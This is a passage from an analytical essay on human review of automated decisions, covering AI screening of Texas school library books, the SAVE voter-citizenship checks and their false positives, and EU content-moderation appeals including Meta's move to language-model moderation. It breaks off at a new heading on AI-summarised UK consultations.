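### Whether reading the books was impossible

Exman was right that staff could not read whole libraries. At six hours a book, 50,000 titles would take one person about 150 years of full-time work. But Mason City had cut its list to about 50 titles before it used ChatGPT. Reading those would have taken 300 hours, or 30 hours each for ten people. Hlas puts the number at over 100, which would double the time. The state would not enforce penalties until January 2024. Pendharkar reports that administrators knew this and removed the books anyway, and the superintendent said this was to make teachers feel protected.

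In New Braunfels, even the shortened list was too long. Five committee members reading 1,500 books each would need 45,000 hours. That is a good reason to use software to decide which books to read first, but not to remove the others before anyone has read them. The district reopened its libraries after two weeks, and nobody could have read 50,000 titles in that time, so it left most books on the shelf unread.

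SB 13 also left districts more time than the closure suggested, because it set no date by which they had to finish reviewing their collections. The Texas Library Association's *SB 13 Implementation FAQs* (2025) say that the law did not require librarians to review or remove books they had already bought under approved policies. This reading is open to challenge, because the law refers to "possession" of prohibited material as well as buying it.

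The Texas Education Agency's non-binding *Guidance Document for Senate Bill (SB) 13 Library Materials Policy* (2025) recommends a slower process. It explains that deciding whether a book is "pervasively vulgar" means reviewing the whole book, and it recommends 30 days' public notice and a board vote before a district removes books after its annual inventory.

Reviewers can also check a flag without reading the whole book. Texas school library books must have at least two reviews from accredited journals, according to a newspaper report quoted in *Texas Schools are Using AI to Screen Library Books* (Price, 2025). A librarian who read those reviews and the flagged passage could probably dismiss many weak flags in a few minutes.

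Slow review has drawbacks too. In the neighbouring Comal district, a challenge typically takes four to eight weeks, during which students cannot borrow the book, according to Community Impact's *New Braunfels Edition* (2025). Slow review also attracts political pressure. Lubbock's parent-led council has been reviewing flagged books since November 2025, and a state senator who helped write SB 13 has called the district's process flawed, as Burt (2026) reported in *Book bans take center stage at Lubbock ISD budget meeting*. In August 2026 Lieutenant Governor Dan Patrick claimed that 80 percent of Texas districts were not complying with the law and threatened further legislation, but Lubbock kept its council. PEN America, using its broad definition, counted 8,193 book bans in Texas schools in 2025–26, but at a hearing that October some senators complained that SB 13 was not keeping enough books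 out, according to Zeeble (2026), in *Texas senators discuss tightening school library book law*.

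## Voter rolls checked against a federal citizenship database

In October 2025 Texas announced that a federal system had identified 2,724 potential noncitizens among the more than 18 million people on its voter roll. Only citizens may vote in federal elections, but most states accept a sworn statement of citizenship at registration without asking for documents, so it is reasonable for officials to check. Their question is also easier to answer than the school librarians' was, because a passport or naturalisation certificate is usually enough to prove citizenship.

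The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) runs the system, called Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements (SAVE). Congress created it in 1986 to help agencies check the immigration status of people applying for public benefits. It was of little use for checking voter rolls because officials had to pay for searches, look people up one at a time and supply an immigration number that voters do not give when they register. In March 2025 President Trump ordered DHS to give states free access to citizenship data. Within two months DHS had connected SAVE to Social Security Administration (SSA) records, which cover most Americans, and let states upload whole voter rolls. According to an investigation by the nonprofit newsrooms ProPublica and The Texas Tribune, one of the officials in charge said on a video call that his team had tested and released the new version in two weeks.

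### How SAVE matches a voter

A state fills in a spreadsheet with each voter's name, date of birth and full or partial Social Security number. DHS passes these details to the SSA, which compares them with its own records and reports whether they match and whether its records show a citizen, someone born abroad or someone who has died. *League of Women Voters v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (2026), a D.C. Circuit ruling in a challenge to the system, describes this exchange. If the SSA's record shows a citizen, the search ends there.

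If it does not, the next step depends on whether the state or the SSA can supply the voter's immigration number. According to the Department of Justice's *Application to Stay the Order of the United States District Court* (2026), which defends the system, SAVE uses the number to search 16 more federal systems, and an analyst reviews any case that is still unresolved, using paper files if necessary. Without the number, the automatic search stops, according to the trial judge's opinion attached to the application. The state then gets a message asking for more information, and DHS instructs it to ask the voter for proof of citizenship. States rarely have the number, so the most thorough part of the search is unavailable for some of the voters who need it most.

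Naturalised citizens are the most likely to be affected by this gap. Many get a Social Security number years before they become citizens. They do not have to tell the SSA about the change until they request a replacement card or claim a benefit, so its records may still list them as foreign. The SSA cautioned that its citizenship data might not be current when used for other purposes. One citizen in the lawsuit tried and failed to correct the record before an election. Some people who became citizens as children, when their parents naturalised, still appear in government databases as green card holders.

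SAVE compares fields in records using rules that people wrote. It does not use machine learning or estimate the probability that someone is a noncitizen. But the clerk who receives the results is in much the same position as a reviewer with a machine-learned score. She gets a name and a label without the records behind them, and the errors mostly affect one group of people. She can find a mistake only if she has other evidence about the voter.

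### Why a very accurate search can produce a bad list

Suppose, for illustration, that a state has 18 million voters, 1,800 of whom are not citizens, and that SAVE flags all 1,800. Suppose it also wrongly flags 0.005 percent of the citizens, or one in 20,000. That adds about 900 citizens to the list, for a total of about 2,700 names. A clerk who assumes everyone on the list is a noncitizen would be wrong about a third of them, even though SAVE was right about 99.995 percent of citizens.

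This is because noncitizens are so rare on voter rolls, one in 10,000 in this example, that even a tiny error rate among citizens produces a comparable number of flags. The errors would also be unevenly spread. If 1.8 million of the voters were naturalised and all the errors fell on them, one in 2,000 naturalised citizens would have to prove their citizenship again.

The published accuracy figures need similar care, because they measure the share of all checks that were correct, not the share of flagged people who were correctly flagged. The Washington Times (2026) reports that the accuracy of the analysts' manual checks fell from 99 percent in 2024 to 98 percent in 2025, and that DHS cut its target to 97 percent. Rosemary Jenks of the Immigration Accountability Project, who wants a national system for telling citizens from noncitizens, told the paper she was "pretty happy with that for a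 government program". At 98 percent accuracy, analysts who check 100,000 people could wrongly flag 2,000 citizens. If they flagged 6,000 people in total, a third of those flagged would be citizens.

By the earlier formula for errors after review, a reviewer has plenty of room to improve a list that is one-third wrong, but she needs evidence and time to examine it.

### What Texas and Missouri told their clerks

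Texas ran its whole voter roll through SAVE and sent each county its share of the 2,724 names. The secretary of state's office, which oversees elections, had not first compared the names with the records of the Texas Department of Public Safety (DPS), which issues driving licences and keeps copies of applicants' proof of citizenship or legal residence. A spokeswoman said the secretary of state's office had not reviewed SAVE's results because the office was not an investigative agency.

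The counties were in the middle of early voting for state and local elections, and they got little guidance. An official in Wharton County reported that a state employee had orders not to tell counties about their lists yet, to avoid worrying them. Some counties waited for instructions, while others mailed letters asking for proof of citizenship. The county was supposed to cancel the registration of any recipient who did not reply within 30 days.

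Missouri was more careful about whom it searched, checking only about 6,000 voters whom it already had some reason to doubt. SAVE initially flagged more than 1,200 people in seven of the ten largest counties alone. In early November, DHS told Missouri and four other states that some of their results were wrong and sent corrected ones. Missouri was less careful about what it did next. It gave counties their lists and told clerks to temporarily block the flagged voters from voting while the state verified the results.

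In January 2026 the state sent out shorter lists and told clerks to restore the voters whom SAVE had flagged by mistake. St. Louis County's list fell from 691 names to 133, and Boone County's from 74 to 33. On these figures, about 81 percent of the first list in St. Louis County and 55 percent in Boone County were false positives. A spokeswoman did not say what had prompted the changes, but DHS had gained access to passport records in the meantime and said this was why one Missouri voter's result had changed. When reporters asked Denny Hoskins, Missouri's secretary of state, whether suspending voters before verifying the results was a problem, he said that was a "good point".

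Texas kept citizens registered if they sent in a document on time, but removed those who did nothing. In Missouri, citizens could lose the ability to vote without missing any deadline, because the state planned to write to them only after its review. But Missouri's later check cleared hundreds of people without requiring them to find any documents. A better design would keep voters on the roll during the review, as Texas did, while officials search records the government already holds, as Missouri did.

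### How some clerks caught the errors

Brianna Lennon, Boone County's clerk, looked up the registration forms of the people on her list. The second form had the initials of one of her staff, who had helped the man register at his naturalisation ceremony. On a group call, clerks from other Missouri counties said they too had recognised neighbours, colleagues and people they had registered at such ceremonies. About 70 clerks from both parties told the speaker of the state House in a letter that there were better ways than SAVE to keep noncitizens off the rolls.

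None of them needed to understand how SAVE worked, because they had a second record. Someone else had made it at another time and for another purpose, so a stale Social Security file could not have affected it. That independence makes a record useful for review. Texas, by contrast, offered to run one county's names through SAVE again. This can help if DHS has added data since the first search, as Missouri found, but otherwise it returns the same mistake.

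The forms also confirmed some flags. In Denton County, north of Dallas, staff found that election workers had registered 14 people who had marked on their forms that they were not citizens. SAVE was useful there because it identified which forms to reread.

In Texas, driving-licence records from the Department of Public Safety (DPS) offered an independent check. Potter County asked DPS about the nine people on its list and learned that three had already shown proof of citizenship. In Travis County, which includes Austin, 11 of 97 had done so. The Texas Tribune reported in December 2025 that eight of the 11 had registered to vote through DPS, while the other three had registered elsewhere. Another 18 people had registered through DPS without leaving proof of citizenship there. DPS records can confirm that a voter is a citizen, but missing proof is only weak evidence that a voter is not, because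 someone who showed a green card to get a licence may have become a citizen since.

Other figures for Travis County are much higher. The trial judge wrote that a quarter of the county's matches had already proved their citizenship, and The Washington Times, citing a county filing, puts the number at 65 of the 97. The figure of 11 is the best documented, because the county could break it down by where people had registered and what DPS had on file.

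On 4 May 2026, the secretary of state's office asked DPS to check all 2,724 names. DPS finished on 16 June, according to emails obtained by Votebeat, a nonprofit newsroom that covers elections. If the office had asked before sending out the lists, they would have gone out about six weeks later, but the counties could have started with DPS's results.

Local knowledge has limits. Lennon had 74 names to look at, but a clerk with 691 will not recognise many of them. A clerk is also more likely to know a neighbour of twenty years than someone who became a citizen last spring and has just moved to the county.

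Election officials needed some willingness to refuse as well as evidence. The City of St. Louis election board followed its attorney's advice not to change anyone's eligibility. Lennon said she would not remove voters purely because SAVE had flagged them. Dee Wilcher, a clerk in Anderson County, Texas, gave flagged voters "many chances" to reply. Frank Phillips, who runs elections in Denton County, also distrusted the list and thought his own rolls might be more accurate. But the state had told him to remove anyone who missed the deadline, so he did. He had the information and competence for meaningful review but did not think he had the authority.

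### What Denton County's silence hides

SAVE flagged 84 voters in Denton County. Phillips's staff got clear answers about 26 of them. Twelve proved they were citizens, and 14 were listed as noncitizens on their forms. The other 58 cases remained unresolved.

The list's error rate is therefore at least 12 out of 84, or 14 percent. If all 58 of the others were citizens, it would be 70 out of 84, or 83 percent. Phillips said his "gut feeling is more of these are citizens than not". The known cases divide almost evenly, but they are a poor guide to the rest. A citizen with a passport has every reason to reply, while a noncitizen who registered by mistake may prefer not to, which would make those who didn't reply less likely to be citizens.

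Citizens also fail to respond for ordinary reasons. Anthony Nel, who came from South Africa as a child and became a citizen at 16 when his parents did, got a letter that looked to him like junk mail. His passport had expired, the new one did not arrive within 30 days, and Denton County cancelled his registration (Hanna, 2026, *Critics fear a midterm purge as the Trump administration promotes program*, Associated Press). In Cameron County, on the Mexican border, a voter's relative told the election administrator that the voter was a citizen but was afraid of meeting federal officers in a county building.

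The statewide estimate has the same weakness. ProPublica and The Texas Tribune collected data from 97 counties and found that more than 5 percent of the voters flagged there had proved to be citizens. This is a minimum, because it leaves out citizens who never answered. Officials could narrow the range by thoroughly tracing a random sample of the voters who never answered. This would take a few days' work and show whether such voters are usually noncitizens or people who threw the letter away.

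### What happens to a voter who does nothing

States have chosen very different default outcomes. Hanna describes several of them, and Putterman (2026), writing for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, explains Florida's.

| State | While officials look into the flag | If the voter does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Texas | Voter stays on the roll | County cancels the registration after 30 days |
| Florida | Voter stays on the roll | County removes the voter after 30 days, though the voter can ask for a hearing |
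| North Carolina | Voter stays on the roll | County must offer a hearing before it can cancel |
| Kansas | County lists the voter as "in suspense" | Voter can still cast a ballot, but officials set it aside and may not count it |
| Missouri, late 2025 | State tells clerks to suspend the voter | Suspension lasts until the state clears the name; letters with a 90-day deadline were to come later |
| Ohio | Board "promptly" cancels once the secretary of state identifies a noncitizen | Voter stays off the roll until he or she shows proof |

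Frank LaRose, Ohio's secretary of state, says that voters' rights are not in danger because showing proof of citizenship restores their registration immediately. Texas has a similar rule, and voters there can show the proof at a polling place. This protects voters who know about the problem and have their papers to hand, but it does less for a voter who learns of the cancellation when she arrives to vote and whose naturalisation certificate is at home.

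The default also affects how much harm a reviewer's mistake does. In North Carolina, a clerk who wrongly accepts a flag still has to defend it at a hearing, where the voter may produce a passport. In Ohio, the board acts first, so nobody looks at other evidence unless the voter brings it.

### The defence that SAVE is only a first step

Brian Broderick, who leads the DHS division responsible for SAVE, accepts that the system cannot always find the latest information about people born abroad. He told ProPublica and The Texas Tribune that if DHS cannot verify someone's citizenship, the state must decide whether that person may be on the roll.

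The Department of Justice also argues that SAVE never identifies a person as a noncitizen, only as someone whose citizenship the government cannot confirm. DHS's standard agreement requires states to seek additional verification, and to provide notice and a hearing or other due process, before removing anyone. The Justice Department adds that the old system would have failed to confirm even more citizens, and it calls the idea that a verification system "can injure someone by working better" counterintuitive. The new system had verified more than 65 million voters since May 2025 and flagged 28,635, about 0.04 percent.

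The agreement is a sensible rule for reviewers. The last argument is weaker, because a system that makes fewer mistakes per search can still cause more citizens to get letters if it does more searches. Before 2025, no state could check 18 million people in SAVE at once. The D.C. Circuit also thought states would predictably act on the results, since they run the checks to decide who is eligible.

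DHS also refers flagged voters for possible criminal investigation, according to Broderick, and The Washington Times counted more than 20,000 such referrals by March 2026. DHS left the checking of flags to the states, Texas left it to the counties, and many counties left it to the voters. Officials at each level could have reviewed each flag, but in the worst cases the first person to examine any evidence was the voter who had received the letter.

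SAVE did find people who should not have been registered. Over a year, Polk County, Florida, confirmed that 69 of the people SAVE had flagged were noncitizens, and removed them. Alachua County removed nine, three of whom had voted within the past four years. Clerks in Texas found that some noncitizens had misunderstood the questions when they got a driving licence, and that election staff had registered others by mistake.

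But the searches have identified few noncitizens anywhere. In seven states with about 35 million registered voters, they identified roughly 4,200 people as noncitizens, or 0.01 percent, including false positives. Utah spent months examining its roll of 2 million and confirmed one noncitizen, who had never voted. Polk County, with less than a quarter as many voters, confirmed 69. The two populations differ, but the gap may also reflect what officials accepted as confirmation. Polk County could not say how many people SAVE had flagged, or how many of those turned out to be citizens.

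### Reinstatement, the courts and the midterms

On 29 July 2026, Texas told counties to immediately reinstate any voter they had removed who had already given DPS proof of citizenship (Contreras, 2026, *Texas finds some registered voters wrongly flagged as noncitizens*). These voters did not have to do anything. Christina Adkins, the state elections director, said that most of SAVE's information matched DPS records, but she could not yet say how many people the instruction covered. There was also no statewide count of the citizens whose registrations counties had cancelled. The instruction came nine months after the lists went out and almost five months after the state's primary elections, so a citizen still off the roll in March could have voted in the primary only by learning of the removal and bringing proof of citizenship.

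By then the courts were giving DHS conflicting orders. On 22 June Judge Sparkle Sooknanan of the federal district court in Washington had set aside the rebuilt SAVE. She ruled mainly that DHS and the SSA had broken laws on sharing personal records, but did not decide a separate claim that the records were too inaccurate for this use. On 7 July a federal court in Florida ordered DHS to restore features of the new system for Florida, Indiana, Iowa and Ohio, which had an earlier settlement with the government. So DHS ran the new version for those four states and switched it off for the rest. Texas and other states could still act on the names they already had.

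On 4 September, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend Sooknanan's ruling. The Supreme Court suspended it on 25 September, with three justices dissenting, so DHS can run the system while the appeal continues. According to NPR's *The Supreme Court revives a controversial data system for citizenship checks* (2026), Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson objected that the majority had not considered the harm to recently naturalised citizens who might lose their registrations or have to prove their citizenship.

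The order came 39 days before the midterm elections of 3 November. Federal law forbids states to remove voters "systematically" in the 90 days before a federal election, so the Associated Press expected little immediate effect in *Supreme Court lets Trump use revamped voter eligibility database* (2026). States could still look up individual voters, which was one of the majority's reasons for allowing the system to run. But an individual search returns the same Social Security record as a bulk upload, so it is more careful only if the clerk also checks other evidence.

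Votebeat noted on the day of the order that checks of whole rolls could resume after the vote. The Supreme Court has also agreed to consider whether the 90-day rule protects people whom a state believes to be noncitizens. If the rule does not protect them, states could send out lists like the one in Texas during the last weeks of a campaign, when there is the least time for clerks to check the lists and for wrongly flagged citizens to find a passport.

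## Content moderation and appeals on social media

In the second half of 2025, TikTok removed about 112 million videos, comments, adverts and other items in the European Union. Its automated systems dealt with 93.8 percent of the offending material before any person saw it, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million*. Platforms handle far more cases than any election office or school library, so they use people mostly for exceptions, such as posts that are hard to judge automatically and complaints from users who think the software made a mistake.

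### From the filter to an outside appeal

Late in 2025, Facebook removed a nude by a Czech art photographer, although the nipples were blurred as Meta, Facebook's owner, requires. The photographer took the dispute to Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body in Dublin, which disagreed with Meta and recommended showing the picture only to adults. Meta restored the picture in March 2026. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) describes the case.

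Software first checks a post, for instance by comparing it with known illegal images or estimating how likely it is to break a rule. Users can also report it. The platform then leaves the post up, removes it, shows it to fewer people or passes it to a human reviewer. If the platform acts against the post, EU law requires it to explain the decision to the person who posted it and disclose any use of automation. The decision stands unless that person complains to the platform. If the platform rejects the complaint, they can go to an outside body.

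Facebook and Instagram users can also appeal to the Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its decisions. The Board takes a small number of cases. Its rulings bind Meta, according to the Board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions*.

### How long a person would have for each post

TikTok had 3,738 moderators for the EU in the first half of 2026, 64 more than in the previous six months, according to Shopifreaks' *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU* (2026). If each of the 3,674 moderators in the second half of 2025 had worked 120 seven-hour days and only checked removals, each would have had about 30,500 to check, or 254 a day, with 99 seconds for each.

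That is long enough to judge an insulting comment, but not a long livestream. So people could just about check every removal, but nobody would be left to look for harmful posts the software had missed. TikTok removes about 0.5 percent of uploaded videos worldwide, according to Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report*. If the share in the EU is similar, people checking every upload would have about half a second for each.

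Complaints are more manageable. TikTok decided 15.4 million of them in the same half-year, according to Maynard's blog post *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, which compiles the reports platforms must file with the EU in a standard format. The same staff could have spent 12 minutes on each complaint if they had done nothing else. The person complaining also knows the post and may be able to explain a joke or quotation that the software misclassified.

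There is good reason to concentrate human effort on appeals, but the time moderators have for them depends on how many people a platform employs. TikTok had 6,354 moderators for the EU in October 2024 and about 40 percent fewer in late 2025.

### What Articles 20 and 21 require

Articles 20 and 21 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU law on online platforms, give users two ways to contest individual decisions. The DSA's duties about ranking apply to whole feeds.

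Article 20 requires platforms to run a free complaints system and keep it open for at least six months after a decision. Users can complain if the platform removes or hides a post, suspends an account or cuts off their income from it. People who reported a post can also complain if the platform left it up. The platform must give reasons for its answer and reverse the decision if the complaint shows it was wrong.

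Complaints may not be decided "solely on the basis of automated means", and appropriately qualified staff must supervise the decisions. The wording is ambiguous, and could mean that a person must consider each complaint. Read more loosely, it could allow software to propose an answer to each one while a qualified employee supervises thousands at once.

The word "solely" has a different effect in Article 20 of the DSA than in Article 22 of the GDPR. A token reviewer may help an organisation avoid Article 22, whereas a platform might add one to comply with Article 20. Article 20 also sets no minimum time for a review.

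Article 21 of the EU's Digital Services Act lets users take a dispute to any outside body that a national regulator has certified for that kind of case. The service must cost the user little or nothing, and a platform that loses pays the body's fees. Both sides must take part in good faith. The result is not binding, so a user who wants an enforceable order still has to go to court.

Appeals bodies mostly decide whether a platform followed its own rules. In the first half of 2025, platforms took 99 percent of their moderation decisions under their own terms rather than in response to reports of illegal content, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). An appeal can therefore establish that a picture complied with a platform's nudity policy, but it is much less useful to someone who thinks the policy is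 too strict.

### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

According to the European Commission, users complained about 165 million moderation decisions in the first two years of the EU's Digital Services Act, and platforms reversed almost 50 million of them (30 percent). The share was higher in the second half of 2025. Maynard found that the largest platforms fully or partly reversed their decisions in 39.1 percent of the 45.3 million complaints for which they disclosed a result. Reversal rates differed greatly between services.

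| Service | Complaints decided, July to December 2025 | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 15.4 million | 46.2% |
| YouTube | 7.0 million | 9.6% |
| Google Shopping | 2.3 million | 90.3% |
| SHEIN | 515,000 | 93.5% |
| Amazon | 427,000 | 67.1% |
| Snapchat | 131,000 | 11.8% |

The share of complaints that lead to a reversal depends on which decisions users complain about, so it doesn't follow that TikTok gets nearly half of its decisions wrong, or that YouTube is five times as accurate. Suppose a platform removes a million posts, 50,000 of them wrongly, and users complain about 40 percent of the wrong removals and 2 percent of the correct ones. The platform then receives 20,000 justified complaints and 19,000 unjustified ones. A perfect reviewer would reverse 51 percent of the removals users complained about, although only 5 percent of all removals were wrong.

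Now suppose the platform makes the same number of mistakes, but the complaint form is harder to find, so users contest only 10 percent of the wrong removals. The reviewer gets 5,000 valid complaints and the same 19,000 invalid ones, and reverses 21 percent of the contested removals.

Platforms also decide appeals against their own decisions, so a worse appeals process can make their moderation look more accurate. If the reviewers in the first example wrongly rejected half of the valid complaints, the reversal rate would fall from 51 percent to 26 percent.

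YouTube's low rate could therefore mean that it makes few mistakes, rejects good complaints or receives many hopeless ones. There is some evidence for the last explanation, since the DSA lets platforms temporarily stop handling complaints from people who keep submitting obviously unfounded ones, and YouTube did so about 1.5 million times in the half-year. But YouTube itself decides which complaints are unfounded. The high rates at online shops may not indicate mistakes, since a seller who supplies a missing document can win a reversal even if the shop was right to remove the listing.

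Dividing reversals by all removals gives a better estimate of the minimum error rate. TikTok removed 175 million videos worldwide in the last quarter of 2025 and reinstated 8.4 million, or 4.8 percent. The true share of wrong removals is probably higher, because many users never appeal.

TikTok's accuracy figure for the EU is hard to reconcile with its record on complaints. It reported that 97.6 percent of its automated decisions in late 2025 were correct, which implies about 2.5 million mistakes among roughly 105 million automated removals. Yet TikTok reversed some 7.1 million decisions after complaints. Many of these may have concerned suspended accounts, hidden posts or removals by human moderators. If not, TikTok must have measured accuracy in a way that left out many of the decisions it later reversed.

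Users took only 14,989 disputes to outside bodies in the half-year, about one for every 3,000 complaints that platforms decided. By Maynard's count, 85.5 percent of the outside decisions went against the platform, but this figure probably includes cases that the platform lost because it sent no evidence. With such cases included, Appeals Centre Europe found against platforms in 88 percent of its decisions between April 2025 and March 2026. Where it had seen the content, the figure was 59 percent. Even the lower figure doesn't measure how often platforms are wrong, because people who pursue a dispute this far are likely to have unusually strong cases.

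### The suspensions that outsiders could not examine

A suspended user can lose friends, photographs and sometimes an income. Suspensions became the most common type of dispute at Appeals Centre Europe soon after it began accepting them in June 2025. By the end of March 2026, users had sent it more than 14,000 requests, and over 5,000 fell within its remit. It had been able to examine the content and decide the case in fewer than 150 of those.

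For each dispute, the centre asks the platform for the account's most recent item that supposedly broke the rules, but the platform usually doesn't provide it. Some platforms said they couldn't find the item, although the user had supplied all the details the centre and the platforms had agreed on. In other cases they sent the text of the user's profile, which was of little use, or argued that Article 21 doesn't cover suspensions for repeated violations, which the centre disputes. Meta supplied the content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible disputes about Facebook and Instagram accounts, or about 2 percent.

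Courthouse News' *Big Tech's moderation mistakes are piling up in Europe's appeals system* reports that Thomas Hughes, the centre's chief executive, said platforms often blame "operational limitations". YouTube raised a more specific objection in 2025, saying the centre lacked the privacy safeguards needed to receive users' data, according to The Sun Malaysia's *YouTube criticised for poor cooperation in EU content dispute cases*. This is a reasonable concern, and YouTube has since signed a data-sharing agreement and begun to send material. But privacy concerns do not explain Meta's record on suspensions, because Meta already sends the centre content in hundreds of disputes about single posts.

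If the platform sends nothing within 30 days, the centre may decide in the user's favour by default. It did so 7,378 times, in 72 percent of all its decisions. In these cases nobody has examined whether the suspension was right, and the platform can still keep the account closed. The centre hears every week from users who expected more from a default decision.

In the few suspension cases it examined, the centre disagreed with the platform 35 percent of the time. This rate may not hold for the thousands it did not examine, because the platforms determined which material the centre saw. They may find it easier to provide a post when the violation is obvious.

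One post may not be enough evidence for reviewing an account closure. If a platform closes an account after ten violations, the tenth may be real even though several earlier ones were mistakes. A reviewer would need the account's whole history to find those mistakes.

Harmful posts that a platform has left online are much easier for the centre to check, since it can follow the link. It examined more than 2,100 of these posts and disagreed with the platform in 63 percent of cases. Only the company whose decision is in dispute can see a removed post or a closed account, so outside review is weakest where the penalty is most severe.

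### Meta's language models

Meta (2026) announced in March that it would hand much more of its moderation to advanced AI over the next few years and rely less on outside contractors. It said the new systems work in languages spoken by 98 percent of people online, whereas the old ones covered about 80 languages. It also said they can respond faster to events and to criminals who keep changing their tactics, and can take over repetitive reviews of graphic material.

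Meta also says they are more accurate. In early tests, they caught twice as many posts illegally or improperly soliciting sex as its review teams did, and made over 60 percent fewer mistakes. They also stopped 5,000 attempts a day to trick people into giving up their login details. No review team had caught these attempts.

The Financial Times reported that by June 2026 large language models had replaced about half of Meta's requests for human review, and that Meta planned for them to handle nine in ten moderation tasks for some kinds of content by the end of the year (cited in heise online, *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*, 2026). The newspaper's sources said the main purpose was to save billions of dollars to help pay for Meta's investments in AI. Meta denies this and points to tests in which the models made 13 percent fewer errors than people and found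 10 percent more violations.

A 13 percent reduction in errors is useful but modest. If human reviewers were wrong in 10 percent of cases, the models would be wrong in 8.7 percent. An average can also hide large differences, since a model may be much better than people at recognising scams but worse at recognising satire. One insider quoted in The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* said the models still remove or hide harmless posts and that such a rapid change has too little oversight. Other internal critics said the performance measures were inadequate, which Meta disputes.

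I think Meta's argument is reasonable for first decisions, since a hurried contractor who checks a more accurate model can easily add more errors than she removes. But the argument depends on Meta knowing that the model is more accurate.

Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) says that the company compares each system with its most experienced reviewers and deploys it only if it consistently beats current methods. Those reviewers' judgments are therefore the standard of correctness. The models also learned partly from people's past decisions on appeals. If Meta keeps few people who regularly judge ordinary posts, it will have fewer recent human decisions for training and testing the models. Older decisions soon become outdated because slang and political insults change quickly.

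Meta says people will still write its policies, train and evaluate the systems, and handle the decisions with the most serious consequences, including reports to the police. It says people will also make the final decision when a user appeals against a disabled account. Meta makes no equally specific promise about appeals over individual posts, although Article 20 of the EU's Digital Services Act covers both.

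### An account ban before the Oversight Board

In June 2026, the Oversight Board decided its first case about a permanent account ban. Meta had disabled an Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers. Two of the account's posts showed a bullseye over a journalist's face. In *Account Ban for Targeting Public Figures* (2026), the Board upheld the ban but strongly criticised how Meta had reached its decision.

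Meta did not review either threat promptly. The journalist had to complain to people she knew at the company, an option unavailable to journalists without such contacts. Her contacts escalated the matter to internal teams twice. After the first escalation, Meta removed a post that called her a whore. It identified the threats and disabled the account only after the second. By then the account had received numerous strikes, Meta's term for recorded violations, but still fewer than the number that triggers automatic removal.

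The Board also considered the delay unfair to the account holder, because earlier action might have given him a chance to change his behaviour. Meta had restricted the account ten times, but on Instagram these restrictions only stop people from broadcasting live. Meta does not temporarily suspend Instagram accounts for breaking its rules, so the next step up is a permanent ban. Its public explanations are also inconsistent, as one page says that a 30-day restriction on creating content may follow five strikes and another says ten.

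More than 750 public comments on the case met the Board's conditions. Most came from users who did not understand why they had lost their accounts or thought the reason was wrong. Many said that Meta had accused them of posting child sexual exploitation material when they had never done so. Some said Meta rejected their appeals within moments. The Board acknowledges that these comments are anecdotal, and people who write to it about bans are not a representative sample. But if Meta rejected an appeal within moments, a person probably did not read it.

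The Board concluded that an appeal is not effective if the company runs "the same decision through the same automated process". It wants users to be able to explain in writing why the platform is wrong, and platforms to prioritize human review in borderline cases. This matters most when a user can lose an account over a single violation. The Board does not object to AI helping with appeals if it takes the user's explanation into account.

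These principles are not binding, and the Board made no formal recommendations because the case was a pilot. The Board also cannot accept appeals from users who have lost their accounts, and heard this case only because Meta referred it. Appeals Centre Europe does not take disputes about child sexual abuse material. A user whom Meta wrongly bans on that ground therefore cannot appeal to either body, although the accusation is among the worst a platform can make.

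### Whether reviewers of exceptions can see a pattern

In 2026 five people appealed to the Oversight Board because Meta had removed posts in which they used slurs positively or about themselves. Meta reversed its decisions after the Board selected the cases. Together, the five cases suggest that Meta's moderation has trouble with reclaimed slurs, a pattern that a moderator who handled only one of them would not have seen.

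Suppose a filter wrongly removes 10,000 such posts in six months and 5 percent of the users complain. If the platform distributes the 500 complaints at random among 3,674 reviewers, about 87 percent will see none, and only about 30 will see more than one. The reviewers might decide every complaint correctly and still not notice the problem with the filter, and the other 9,500 posts would stay down. The pattern would be easier to see if the platform sent complaints about the same rule or language to the same small team, or kept a record that grouped reversed removals by the word or image that triggered them.

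Reviewers who see only complaints also misjudge the software. In the earlier example, the filter had a 5 percent error rate, but half of the complaints about it were justified. A reviewer who judged the filter by those complaints would think its error rate was ten times higher than it was. She would also not know how it treats people who never complain, or how many harmful posts it misses.

Outside groups have found some of these gaps by submitting disputes in bulk. digiQ, a Slovak association, sent Appeals Centre Europe posts attacking Roma people, migrants, religious minorities and others, mostly in Slovak. The centre examined the content and disagreed with the platforms in 84 percent of these disputes. The posts had either got past the filters or never been assessed. This is good evidence of a weakness in Slovak-language moderation, but not of its size, because digiQ chose what to submit.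 The centre sent platforms more than 1,000 decisions on cases from digiQ and two similar organisations, and knows of only a handful that they carried out.

The Oversight Board can address patterns more directly by recommending changes to Meta's rules and systems. Meta had responded to 326 of the Board's recommendations by the end of 2025, according to its own *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026). However, Meta can respond without making a change, and the Board depends on the cases that reach it.

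A platform could check its removals more systematically by having people review a random sample, including those nobody contested. It would need roughly 1,800 cases to estimate an error rate of about 5 percent to within one percentage point. At 12 minutes each, these would take one person less than three months. Reviewing a separate sample for each of the EU's 24 official languages within the six months would occupy ten or eleven people, out of TikTok's 3,674.

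Random samples are less effective at finding harmful posts that the software misses. If one post in 1,000 breaks the rules, a sample of 1,800 will contain about two. Finding enough to reveal a pattern requires people who know where to look and which words to search for, as digiQ did in Slovak.

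## Public consultations summarised by AI

The UK government runs around 600 public consultations a year, asking people and organisations what they think of a proposal before it decides. Some attract more than 100,000 responses, many in the respondents' own words, and officials have begun to use AI to sort these answers and count the arguments in them. These summaries are harder to check than a flag on a single voter, which a clerk can compare with that voter's registration form. An official who doubts a summary of 50,000 answers would have to read the answers themselves, and officials use AI summaries because they don't have time to do that.

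### From answers to themes

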